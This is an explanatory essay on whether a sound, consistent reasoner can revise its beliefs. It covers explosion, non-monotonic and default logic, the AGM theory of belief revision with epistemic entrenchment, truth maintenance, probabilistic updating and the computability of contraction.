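# Consistency and belief revision: can a sound reasoner change its opinions?

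## What do consistency, soundness and monotonic reasoning mean?

Belief revision means changing a body of beliefs to accept new information, and giving up old beliefs that conflict with it. Philosophers study it to find out what a rational person ought to do, and computer scientists study it because a machine that acts in the world repeatedly has to correct its beliefs. Both start from deductive logic, the logic of mathematical proof, which has no step for taking a conclusion back. In its standard form, a single contradiction also lets a reasoner prove anything. Yet people take conclusions back every day and often hold beliefs that conflict. Can an agent (a person or machine that forms beliefs and acts on them) change its mind and still meet the standards that logicians set for proofs? The answer depends on which standard is meant, and the standards are easy to confuse.

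### Proof, consistency and truth

A formal system consists of a language, which determines what counts as a formula; axioms, which are the starting formulas; and rules of inference, which permit steps from formulas to further formulas. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line is a theorem. This definition does not depend on truth, and someone who understood none of the symbols could check a proof. Suber notes in *Gödel's Proof* that if there are mechanical tests for formulas, axioms and rules, there is also one for proofs. However, systems strong enough for arithmetic usually have no mechanical test for theorems. Checking a proof only requires reading it, but a search for a proof that does not exist might never end.

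The same definitions work for an agent, with its beliefs in place of the axioms. A set of beliefs is consistent if the rules never lead from it to both a statement P and its negation, not-P.

Soundness concerns truth, and the word has two senses. A rule is sound if it never leads from truths to a falsehood, which is how Arbital's *An introductory guide to modern logic* uses the term. Modus ponens (from P and "if P then Q", infer Q) is an example. An agent or a whole system is sound if all of its conclusions are true. A system with sound rules and true axioms is therefore sound, but a false axiom removes that guarantee.

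Suppose a traveller believes that the last train leaves at 11:40, and that if it does, there is time for dinner. She concludes by modus ponens that there is time for dinner. In fact the train leaves at 10:40 and there is no time. Her rule is sound and her beliefs are consistent, even though one of her premises and her conclusion are false. Her beliefs are consistent because they would all be true in a situation where the train left at 11:40 and there was time for dinner. Anything she derived from them by sound rules would also be true in that situation. A statement and its negation cannot both be true in the same situation, so she could not derive a contradiction.

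An agent whose conclusions are all true must be consistent, but a consistent agent can be wrong about nearly everything. *baby arithmetic* (2013), a set of study notes on Gödel's theorems, therefore describes consistency as weaker than soundness. Consistency is a syntactic property that depends on which strings of symbols the rules produce, while soundness depends on what the strings mean.

Reasoning is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Write Cn(A) for everything that follows from a set of premises A. Then:

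if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B)

If every premise in A is also in B, whatever follows from A also follows from B. Classical logic has this property because adding premises to a proof leaves each line with the justification it had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) argues for the property in terms of truth. A conclusion follows when it is true on every interpretation that makes all the premises true, and a new premise can rule out some of these interpretations but never add any.

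### How one contradiction proves everything

Monotonicity would be harmless to someone who never made a mistake, but it is a problem for everyone else because of explosion, the rule of classical logic that every statement follows from a contradiction. The rule can be derived in only two steps, even though it looks absurd. Suppose an agent believes both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement.

1. P (a belief).
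2. Not-P (another belief).
3. P or Q (from line 1, since if P is true then "P or anything" is true).
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, since one of P and Q holds and it is not P).

Let P be "the bakery opens on Sundays" and Q be "the Moon is hollow". A person who believes P because of one neighbour and not-P because of another can prove that the Moon is hollow, and can prove in the same way that it is not.

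The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to the twelfth-century logician William of Soissons, although it is now named after C. I. Lewis. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and Aristotle's logic of syllogisms does without it, as the encyclopedia article *Paraconsistent Logics* observes. In the late fifteenth century, a school of logicians in Cologne rejected disjunctive syllogism, the rule behind line 4. Their objection has some merit, because line 4 depends on ruling out P, which was the only support for line 3. Paraconsistent logics, in which explosion fails, have to reject at least one step of the argument.

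Sound rules do not prevent explosion. Both steps are sound, and so is explosion itself, because P and not-P are never true together and the rule therefore never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when all the premises are true, so it guarantees nothing about what an agent concludes from premises that cannot all be true.

### Tweety

The standard example of a conclusion that should be withdrawn concerns a bird named Tweety. In *Logic for a Lifetime*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis (1994) tells it in chronological order and credits it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. At first, a reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety can fly. Later, the reasoner learns that Tweety is an ostrich and withdraws the conclusion.

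In a monotonic system, "Tweety flies" follows from the premises that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly. If we add that Tweety is an ostrich and that no ostrich flies, "Tweety does not fly" follows too. The first proof still holds because its premises are still there, so the system now contains a contradiction, from which it can prove in two more steps that the Moon is hollow. The only way to remove the contradiction is to give up a premise, and the obvious candidate is "all birds fly", which was never true.

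One could replace it with "all birds fly except ostriches", and then add penguins, kiwis and birds with broken wings, but the list of exceptions has no end. Worse, before concluding that a particular bird flies, the agent would have to prove that it is none of the exceptions, which it cannot do when all it knows is that Tweety is a bird. People seem to use a default instead, a rule that permits a conclusion unless there is information against it. With the default "birds usually fly", an agent that learns Tweety is an ostrich drops the conclusion that Tweety flies but keeps all its premises. Reasoning in which added information can remove a conclusion is called non-monotonic.

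In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes deductive arguments from defeasible ones, whose conclusions can be overturned by further information. A person can rationally retract the conclusion of a defeasible argument while keeping all its premises, which is impossible with a deductive argument. For example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one in Australia. She has to give up her conclusion, but not her premise that the swans she saw earlier were white.

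Pollock also distinguishes two ways in which information can defeat a conclusion. Suppose we have concluded that all swans are white, and Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that they are not. His report is a reason to think the conclusion false, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Then a reliable friend tells us that Herbert is incompetent. This gives us a reason not to rely on his report, but it is not evidence about the colour of swans, since Herbert might be right by accident. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. With Herbert's report undercut, the conclusion that all swans are white stands again.

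The ordinary standard for a monotonic logic is that true premises lead to true conclusions. Non-monotonic logics violate this standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on them, and aim for conclusions that hold plausibly or typically. If Tweety is an ostrich, "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly" are both true but "Tweety flies" is false, so the default is not a sound rule. An agent that relies on defaults can therefore come to believe falsehoods even if all its initial beliefs were true.

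### Minsky's complaint and Perlis's reply

Minsky had attacked logic as a model of thought twenty years before Perlis wrote, in a long memo on another subject. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed that people understand a new situation by retrieving a ready-made structure from memory, such as a "frame" for a living room or a child's birthday party. The blanks in a frame normally already hold default values, which better information easily displaces. In the last section, a sort of appendix, he explained why he did not expect the same from systems that keep facts separate from general laws of inference.

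Suppose we want a machine not to cross the road if a car is coming. It can try for a limited time to prove that a car *is* coming, and cross if it finds no proof. Requiring it to prove that no car is coming would not work, because there is usually no such proof, and telling it the whole truth about speeds and blind driveways only makes proof less practical. PLANNER, an AI programming language of the period, allowed programs to act on a failed search for a proof, but a pure deductive system does not, because it cannot use that failure as a premise.

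Adding axioms cannot repair such a system either, because axioms only permit new conclusions and never forbid any. If the machine derives a mass of useless theorems and its designer adds axioms about relevance, it will derive the same theorems together with, in Minsky's words, "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". He gave nearness as an example. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. This rule is useful for two or three steps, but without a limit it makes everything near everything else. Minsky wanted a way to stop the rule after about three uses unless there was a good reason to continue. A logician can correctly answer that the rule is false and does not belong among the axioms, but this does not help much, because people do use the rule for a few steps, usually without error.

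Minsky also did not believe that "consistency is necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He argued that nobody is ever completely consistent, and that what matters is how one handles conflict and learns from mistakes. He first defines "consistent" as "No false statements can be proven", which is soundness, but a few lines later correctly describes it as a requirement that the axioms imply no contradictions. His case against soundness is strong, since a learner that never held a false belief would have no mistakes to learn from. His case against consistency proper is weaker, because the fact that people are inconsistent does not show that they are better off for it, and in a classical system one contradiction makes every statement a theorem.

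At least three non-monotonic logics existed by 1980, but Perlis did not think they had solved the main problem. He wrote that Minsky "may have misdiagnosed" it. Classical logic does fail as a model of everyday reasoning, but Perlis attributes this mainly to omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its axioms. Replacing a monotonic logic with a non-monotonic one does not remove that assumption. In what Perlis calls the standard model, the agent holds at once every conclusion that its axioms support. When new information arrives, reasoning stops while a separate procedure updates the axioms and removes whatever has lost its support. The agent then holds every conclusion of the new set.

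The usual defence is that omniscience is an idealization, like the ideal gas in physics. Perlis's more interesting objection is to the pause in reasoning. Before new information can become an axiom, the agent has to decide whether to trust it. Perlis accepts without apparent thought a television meteorologist's report that last night's low was one degree below zero. When his four-year-old son tells him that Bill Clinton is six feet eight inches tall, he rejects it, because the boy often exaggerates and the news would surely have mentioned it. He reaches that decision by reasoning from much of what he knows about children and presidents, at a point when the standard model assumes that no reasoning takes place. Similarly, someone who has watched Tweety fly and then hears that Tweety is an ostrich may well believe what she saw, or wonder whether she was watching a different bird.

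Each of these cases is a clash between an old belief and a new report. Contradictions are therefore as common as changes of belief, and Perlis thinks they are useful because they show the agent which beliefs to re-examine. An omniscient reasoner with a classical logic cannot use them this way, because once it believes both P and not-P, it also believes every other statement and its negation, and has no basis for choosing between them.

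This weakens Minsky's argument less than it may seem. An agent that draws its conclusions one at a time has a real advantage, because it can stop before line 3 of the derivation of explosion. But it still believes both that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not, and it needs some way to withdraw one of these beliefs. Minsky's complaints about the control of deduction are also close to Perlis's own diagnosis. Minsky tells of a famous mathematician who was warned that one more logical step would lead his proof into paradox, and who replied in all seriousness that he would not take that step.

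*An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues including Perlis, brings out a practical side of the complaint about omniscience. The non-monotonic logics specified which conclusions a smart reasoner ought to reach, typically an infinite set, but gave system builders little or no indication of how to reach them or in what order.

### What follows and what to believe

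Part of the trouble comes from treating logic as a set of instructions for thinking, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Implication is a relation between statements, while reasoning is the process by which people add and abandon beliefs. Modus ponens, the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q, holds without exception, but no exceptionless rule about belief corresponds to it. Someone who believes both premises may find Q absurd, and then she should give up one of the premises.

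A café owner deduces from the day's delivery and stock counts that she sold minus four coffees. Even if the deduction is valid, she looks for the box she miscounted instead of believing the result. A proof of an unwelcome conclusion can be a reason to accept the conclusion or to drop a premise, and the proof itself doesn't determine which.

Harman's second reason for keeping implication and reasoning apart is that drawing every implication would clutter the mind. Any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, most of them trivial, and a finite mind that stored as many as it could would have no room for anything else. If he is right, the omniscient reasoner of the standard model is a poor ideal, whether or not anything could approximate it. He also allowed exceptions to the rule "Avoid inconsistency!". A person who discovers a conflict among her beliefs may lack the time or ability to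 find the best repair, and then she should sometimes put up with the contradiction and try to keep it fairly isolated. Harman (2011) adds in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that what to do after discovering an inconsistency is a question for a theory of reasoning, and that formal logic does not automatically supply the answer.

Monotonicity is a property of implication. "Tweety flies" will always follow from the old premises, but nobody has to keep believing those premises. A purely deductive reasoner can therefore change its mind by dropping a premise, and its rules stay sound. It still needs a way to choose which premise to drop, and formal theories of belief revision address that choice.

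The logician Koji Tanaka describes Harman's position as the orthodox one among philosophers and logicians, but argues that anyone who rejects explosion should reject it too. Harman's position is certainly in tension with the case against explosion in *Paraconsistent Logics*, which is that a person with conflicting beliefs would have to conclude everything. If Harman is right, nobody has to conclude anything merely because it follows, so that case needs a different basis. Harman (2012) does keep a modest link between implication and belief in *Change in View*. He holds that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply P *can* be a reason to believe P.

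### Two occasions for changing one's mind

Pollock calls reasoning synchronically defeasible when new information can overturn its conclusions, as when we learn that Tweety is an ostrich. He calls it diachronically defeasible when further reasoning alone can overturn them, as when the café owner found the fault by calculating from figures she already had. Similarly, someone may believe for a week that the 10th is a Monday and that the dentist expects her on Thursday the 12th, until she counts the days and realizes that if the 10th is a Monday, the 12th is a Wednesday.

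Formal work has mostly dealt with new information, partly because an omniscient reasoner already holds every consequence of its beliefs and so cannot discover one. New evidence can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable when the agent drew it, whereas a contradiction among the agent's own beliefs, if all its rules are sound, proves that at least one premise was false all along. These two kinds of revision may be hard to distinguish in practice. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, suggest that for a reasoner working in real time, correcting errors and reasoning non-monotonically may be much the same thing. An agent also cannot rely on finding its hidden contradictions in advance, because no general algorithm exists for recognising them.

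Let B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on be the sets of statements that an agent believes at successive moments. The agent revises when it drops a statement it believed at the previous moment. At a given moment, it is consistent if no contradiction follows from its beliefs, and sound if they are all true. It is useful if it reaches the conclusions it needs in time to act on them, including those, like "Tweety flies", for which it has good evidence but no proof. An agent that believes nothing is consistent and sound but not useful. An agent that is sound at every moment never has an error to correct, so if it drops a statement whose truth does not change with time, it loses a truth. The question is which of consistency, soundness and usefulness an agent can keep while it revises, and whether it can keep them at every moment or only in the long run.

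## How can an agent change its beliefs and keep them consistent?

An agent that finds a conflict among its beliefs has to give one up, and logic alone does not determine which. Most formal work on that choice goes back to *On the logic of theory change* (1985), by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, where repealing a rule achieves nothing if it still follows from the remaining rules. Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences. Their theory, called AGM, is still the standard one.

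### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows from its members, so that K = Cn(K). This is the omniscience that Perlis objected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by interpreting K as what the agent is *committed* to believing, whether or not it has worked all of it out. On this reading, AGM is a theory of how an agent's commitments should change, and doesn't specify how the agent actually thinks.

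A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. The result is everything that follows from K and p together: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Only expansion has a formula that determines the result. Suppose someone believes that the museum closes on Mondays, that today is Monday, and therefore that the museum is closed. If she deletes only the last belief, she will have to accept it again, because it follows from the other two. To contract by it, she has to give up at least one of those as well, and the definition of contraction doesn't specify which.

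The Levi identity reduces revision to the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent first removes not-p (written ¬p) and then adds p. If she added p first, her new belief set, K + p, would contain a contradiction and therefore, by explosion, every sentence in the language. That set is the same whatever she believed before, so she could not use it to tell which beliefs she had held or how to repair them.

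Revision has six basic postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision ought to meet.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
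| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

The 1985 paper showed that the six postulates can be satisfied together, using a construction called partial meet contraction. To remove p, an agent takes all the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps the sentences that the selected subsets share. If the agent contracts in this way and then applies the Levi identity, its revisions satisfy all six postulates, and every operation that satisfies them can be constructed this way. An agent can therefore accept any sequence of consistent inputs, use classical logic throughout, and have consistent beliefs after every step.

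However, the postulates also permit some very bad revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent can satisfy the AGM postulates even if, whenever new information p conflicts with its beliefs, it discards them all and keeps only p and its consequences. A traveller who believed that the last train left at 11:40 and learns that it leaves at 10:40 could also lose her belief about her own name and still comply. AGM was motivated by the idea that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible, but the six postulates guarantee this only when the new information doesn't conflict with what the agent already believes.

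### A black bird from Sweden

*Inconsistency Handling* (Strass, 2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the choice with an example. An agent believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. She infers that the bird is white. Then she looks in the trap and sees that the bird is black.

To accept this, she first has to contract by "the bird is white". The inference needs all four premises, so giving up any one of them is enough. She could drop any of fifteen combinations of premises, but only four of these contain a single premise. If she drops just one, the three she keeps and the bird's colour together imply that the fourth is false, so she goes from believing that premise to believing it is false.

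| Premise she gives up | What she then believes |
|---|---|
| All European swans are white | Some European swan is not white |
| The bird is a swan | The bird is not a swan |
| The bird comes from Sweden | The bird comes from somewhere else |
| Sweden is part of Europe | Sweden is not part of Europe |

All four outcomes satisfy the postulates. Hardly anyone would choose the last one, and Gärdenfors introduced epistemic entrenchment to represent the reason. One belief is more entrenched than another if the agent is more reluctant to give it up, because it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. Write p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". Then, unless p is a logical truth (which no agent can give up), the agent keeps a belief q when contracting by p on this condition:

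q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and p < (p ∨ q)

The "p or q" (p ∨ q) is there because the agent is about to take seriously the possibility that p is false. If she holds "p or q" more firmly than p, she still has grounds for q after giving up p.

Suppose our agent examined the bird herself and read the ring on its leg, but got her generalization about swans from a children's book. She might give the generalization rank 1, "it comes from Sweden" rank 2, "it is a swan" rank 3 and "Sweden is in Europe" rank 4. Let an argument have the rank of its lowest-ranked premise, and let a derived sentence have the rank of the highest-ranked argument for it. "The bird is white" depends on all four premises, so its rank is 1. "The bird is white or it is a swan" follows from "it is a swan" alone, so its rank is 3. Since 3 is higher than 1, she keeps the belief that the bird is a swan. She keeps the two beliefs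 about Sweden for the same reason. But she gives up the generalization, because "the bird is white or all European swans are white" has only rank 1, no higher than "the bird is white".

An ornithologist who has seen thousands of white swans, but has only a dealer's word for where this bird came from, would give rank 1 to "it comes from Sweden". By the same calculation, she would conclude that the dealer was wrong. If two premises tie for the lowest rank, the agent gives up both.

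Gärdenfors thought that natural laws should generally be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. This is sensible up to a point, but the evidence against a law always consists of single facts. An agent who ranked every law above every fact about particular birds would go on believing that all European swans are white even after seeing black ones in Europe. Each time, it would conclude that the bird was not a swan or not from Europe.

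Suppose the bird really is a black swan from Sweden. The ornithologist has accepted a true report and revised her beliefs as the AGM postulates require. Yet she has kept a false generalization and replaced a true belief about the bird's origin with a false one. Her beliefs are still consistent, but more of them are false. AGM allows this because its postulates don't require beliefs to be true.

### Defaults and the Nixon example

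AGM describes how to respond to a conflict. It does not explain how an agent comes to believe that Tweety flies in the first place. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, does this with explicit rules. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief revision, give their form:

α : β / γ

If the agent believes α, and β is consistent with what it believes, it may conclude γ. For Tweety, α is "Tweety is a bird", and β and γ are both "Tweety flies".

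Deciding which defaults apply is difficult because the agent's beliefs include the conclusions of its other defaults, so whether one default applies can depend on whether another did. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of beliefs and check the guess. To check a candidate set E, we start from the known facts, draw all logical consequences, and apply every default whose α has been reached and whose β does not conflict with E. If this produces exactly E, then E is an extension, a set of beliefs that an agent could reasonably hold given those facts and defaults.

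The best-known example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If we guess that Nixon was a pacifist, the Quaker default applies and the Republican default does not, because its conclusion conflicts with the guess. The result matches the guess. The guess that he was not a pacifist works the same way, with the defaults reversed. If we guess that the final set leaves the matter open, both defaults apply and produce a contradiction, which does not match the guess. If we guess a contradictory set, both defaults are blocked and only the original facts remain, so this guess fails too. There are therefore exactly two extensions, and both are consistent.

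A credulous agent adopts one of the two extensions, while a sceptical agent believes only what both extensions contain. That includes Nixon's religion and party but not whether he is a pacifist. The sceptical policy resembles partial meet contraction, which also keeps only what several acceptable sets have in common. Neither agent has to hold contradictory beliefs, because Reiter proved that every extension is consistent if the facts are.

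Some sets of defaults have no extension. One example is the single rule "if it is consistent to suppose that Ann will come, conclude that she won't". If a guess leaves out "Ann won't come", the rule applies and adds it, but if the guess includes that sentence, the rule is blocked and nothing else supports the sentence. Reiter showed that an extension always exists when β and γ are the same sentence in every default, as in the Tweety and Nixon examples.

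### Keeping a record of reasons

Default logic specifies which sets of beliefs are acceptable, but a program also needs a way to move from one set to the next. By 1979, Jon Doyle had built a system for this, called the truth maintenance system. It records the reasons for each belief, called justifications, and labels the belief IN if the agent currently accepts it and OUT if not. A justification can require some beliefs to be IN and others to be OUT. For example, "Tweety flies" is IN as long as "Tweety is a bird" is IN and "Tweety is an exceptional bird" is OUT. When the system learns that Tweety is an ostrich, "Tweety is an exceptional bird" becomes IN and "Tweety flies" becomes OUT, along with any belief supported only by "Tweety flies".

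When a contradiction appears, the system follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. Doyle's method, dependency-directed backtracking, replaced the simpler practice of undoing the most recent assumptions first, even if they were unrelated to the contradiction. In the swan case, the system would trace "the bird is white" to its four premises and leave the agent's beliefs about trains alone. But it has no principled way to choose which of the four to withdraw. Almeida and Casals note that the literature on truth maintenance did not systematically address preferences between beliefs, which entrenchment supplies.

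AGM does not record the reasons for an agent's beliefs. Alechina, Jago and Logan point out in *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction* that an AGM agent who gives up a belief may keep other beliefs that were justified only by it, provided they are consistent with the rest. If our agent inferred that the bird's owner had a Swedish export permit because the bird came from Sweden, she could stop believing that it came from Sweden and still believe that the owner had the permit.

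The absence of reasons also causes trouble for recovery, the most disputed AGM postulate. Recovery is one of the six postulates for contraction, and it requires that removing p and then adding it again restores every original belief: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It is meant to keep the agent from giving up more beliefs than necessary. But suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, and she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source informs her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she must again believe in both the son and the daughter. This is because recovery required her to keep the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which she held only because she believed in the son. With a record of reasons, both beliefs would have gone OUT when she learned that the book was a novel,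 and the news of a child would not have brought them back.

Later theorists brought something like Doyle's records into logic by working with belief bases. A belief base is a set, usually finite, of the beliefs that an agent holds in their own right. The agent's other beliefs are derived from these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two political observers, Abe and Bob. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and separately that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it, and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The same sentences follow from both bases. When both men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. In AGM, this difference would have to come from their entrenchment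 orderings, since their belief sets are identical.

### Translating revision into non-monotonic inference

Belief revision and default reasoning began as separate subjects, one about accepting new facts and the other about guessing in the absence of facts. Makinson and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Relations between the logic of theory change and nonmonotonic logic*, connected them with a translation. Write p |~ q for "q follows non-monotonically from p", and let K be a fixed set of background beliefs. Then:

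p |~ q if and only if q ∈ K * p

To find out what follows from p by default, an agent can revise its background beliefs K by p and see what the result contains. Suppose K contains "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" and "Tweety is not an ostrich", along with the more firmly entrenched belief "no ostrich flies". Revising K by "Tweety is a bird" causes no conflict, so the result contains "Tweety flies". Revising K by "Tweety is a bird and an ostrich" removes the two weaker beliefs, and the result contains "Tweety does not fly". Strengthening the premise has removed a conclusion, even though the consequence operation Cn is monotonic and both results are closed under it.

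"Birds usually fly" is unsound as a rule of inference, but the translation uses only sound rules, so a bad conclusion comes instead from a false sentence in K, "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies."

Properties of revision become properties of inference. Beyond the six basic postulates, AGM has two supplementary ones, and one of these, subexpansion, is especially informative:

if ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q)

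This means that an additional premise q can remove conclusions drawn from p only if not-q was one of those conclusions. Learning that Tweety is brown removes nothing, because the reasoner had not concluded that Tweety was not brown. An AGM reasoner is therefore monotonic until it learns something that contradicts one of its conclusions.

Almeida and Casals report that Gärdenfors called revision and non-monotonic reasoning "two sides of the same coin", but they add that other accounts treat the two as solving different problems. Reiter's logic does not fit the translation between them exactly. Suppose an agent assumes by default that a caller was Ann, and has a second default that if the caller was Ann or Bob, it was not Ann. With no further facts there is one extension, in which the caller was Ann. The second default never applies, because the agent can derive "Ann or Bob" only from its belief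 that the caller was Ann. Now somebody tells the agent that the caller was Ann or Bob, which it already believed. The second default can now apply, which creates another extension in which the caller was Bob, and a sceptical agent stops believing that the caller was Ann. In AGM, by contrast, vacuity guarantees that a consistent agent changes nothing when it hears what it already believes. AGM's result seems preferable here, because the agent has learned nothing new.

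### Degrees of belief

An agent can also avoid flat belief altogether and assign probabilities. The standard rule for changing them is Bayesian conditioning. After learning s, the agent's new probability for any statement x is

P′(x) = P(s ∧ x) / P(s)

Suppose an agent knows that Tweety is a bird. It gives "Tweety flies" a probability of 0.95, "Tweety is an ostrich" 0.001, and "Tweety is an ostrich that flies" 0.00001, to allow for mistakes about ostriches. When it learns that Tweety is an ostrich, the probability that Tweety flies falls to 0.00001/0.001, or 0.01, and the probability that Tweety does not fly rises from 0.05 to 0.99. The two probabilities add up to 1 before and after, and the other axioms of probability hold too, so the agent stays coherent even though the evidence nearly eliminates a strong expectation. It also doesn't have to retract anything, since 0.95 was a reasonable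 estimate on the evidence it had.

Conditioning is an attractive way to change one's mind and stay consistent, but an agent that only conditions can never take back anything it has learned. If it conditions on "Tweety is an ostrich", that sentence gets probability 1 and its negation gets probability 0. If the agent then learns that Tweety is an emu instead, the rule requires division by zero. An AGM agent, by contrast, can give up any belief except a logical truth.

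The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more cautious rule, in which evidence raises the probability of s to a value below 1. If a hurried report raises the probability of "Tweety is an ostrich" only to 0.9, the probability of flight falls to about 0.10, and a later report can raise that probability again. Sven Ove Hansson (2023) used Jeffrey's rule to join the two theories. He allowed probabilities infinitely close to 1, and counted a statement as fully believed if it had such a probability or a probability of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that for consistent inputs, the model's changes in full belief are exactly the AGM revisions.

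Probability theory still assumes logical omniscience. Its axioms require a probability of 1 for every logical truth and 0 for every contradiction, so an agent that has not noticed a contradiction in a statement may violate them by giving it a probability above 0.

### Can an agent check for consistency?

Each of these methods requires a check that may be impossible to carry out. To revise by p, an AGM agent has to know whether not-p follows from its beliefs. To apply a default, Reiter's agent has to know whether β is consistent with its beliefs. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide such questions for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". An algorithm exists for propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and" and "not", but Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision there as generally co-NP-complete. In practice, this means that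 the time the known methods take can grow exponentially with the number of beliefs.

Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, found a further obstacle that remains even if an algorithm can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. In a broad class of expressive logics, take any theory that contains infinitely many sentences, no two of them equivalent. Some contraction functions for that theory satisfy all the AGM postulates, yet no computer program can calculate them. They prove this by building a different contraction that satisfies the postulates from each ordering of a certain infinite set of sentences. There are uncountably many orderings but only countably many programs, so no program can calculate most of these contractions.

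This result has limited practical importance, although Klumpp and Ribeiro call it severe and disruptive. An agent needs only one good contraction function. Most real numbers are uncomputable too, and engineers work with the computable ones. Klumpp and Ribeiro also identify an infinite class of contraction functions that satisfy every postulate and that a program can compute. These functions are for linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the light will eventually turn green" that engineers use to specify hardware and software. They operate on finite machines that represent beliefs and read infinite sequences of events.

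Alechina and colleagues instead made the logic weaker. Their agent's memory holds simple facts and negated facts, and its program holds rules of the form "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then B". Whenever a rule fires, the agent records which facts supported the conclusion, much as Doyle's system did. To give up A, it looks at each recorded reason for A, removes the weakest fact in it, and works backwards in the same way until A has no support left. This takes time proportional to kr + n, where r is the number of rules, k the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of facts in memory. The operation satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except recovery, and the Cleopatra example suggests that losing it matters little.

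This agent is consistent only in a weaker sense, because it looks only for direct contradictions, in which a fact and its negation are both in memory. Suppose its rules are "if it rains, the match is off" and "if it does not rain, the match is off", and its memory contains "the match is on". These are inconsistent in classical logic, but an agent that has no information about the rain will never notice. Its rules are also a permanent part of its program. In the swan case, if "European swans are white" were one of them, the agent could doubt where the bird came from or whether it was a swan, but it could never give up the generalization. Another approach is to keep a rich logic and correct contradictions in stages as they come to light, which means the agent sometimes holds inconsistent beliefs in the meantime.

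### Refusing new information, and changing one's mind twice

Under the success postulate, an agent must believe whatever it hears. But Perlis rightly did not believe his four-year-old son about Bill Clinton's height. Theorists have since developed many forms of non-prioritized revision, in which new information has no automatic priority over old beliefs. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent ignores any input that conflicts with a protected core of its beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts an input if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. Selective revision allows the agent to accept part of an input, so Perlis could have concluded that Clinton was tall without believing that he was six feet eight.

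These proposals fix the postulate but don't answer Perlis's complaint. He wanted a theory to include the reasoning that decides what is credible, and they take the set of credible sentences or the protected core as given. Semi-revision comes closer to answering him. The agent adds the new sentence to its belief base, finds the contradiction, and then removes whichever of the conflicting beliefs it values least, possibly the new one. This works only for belief bases, because a logically closed belief set would contain every sentence as soon as the contradictory one was added. The agent's beliefs are deliberately inconsistent for a moment, because it has to consider the conflicting beliefs together to choose between them.

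The original theory also leaves a gap when the agent changes its mind a second time, because it takes a belief set and an entrenchment ordering but returns only a new belief set. The agent who gave up her generalization about swans knows what she now believes, but not how firmly, and she needs this for her next revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four additional postulates in 1997. Under one of them, if q implies p, learning p and then q should have the same result as learning q alone. Someone who hears that a visitor is from Europe and then that he is from Sweden should end up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the second report. Many other proposals for how the ordering should change have followed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opinions about them still differ widely.

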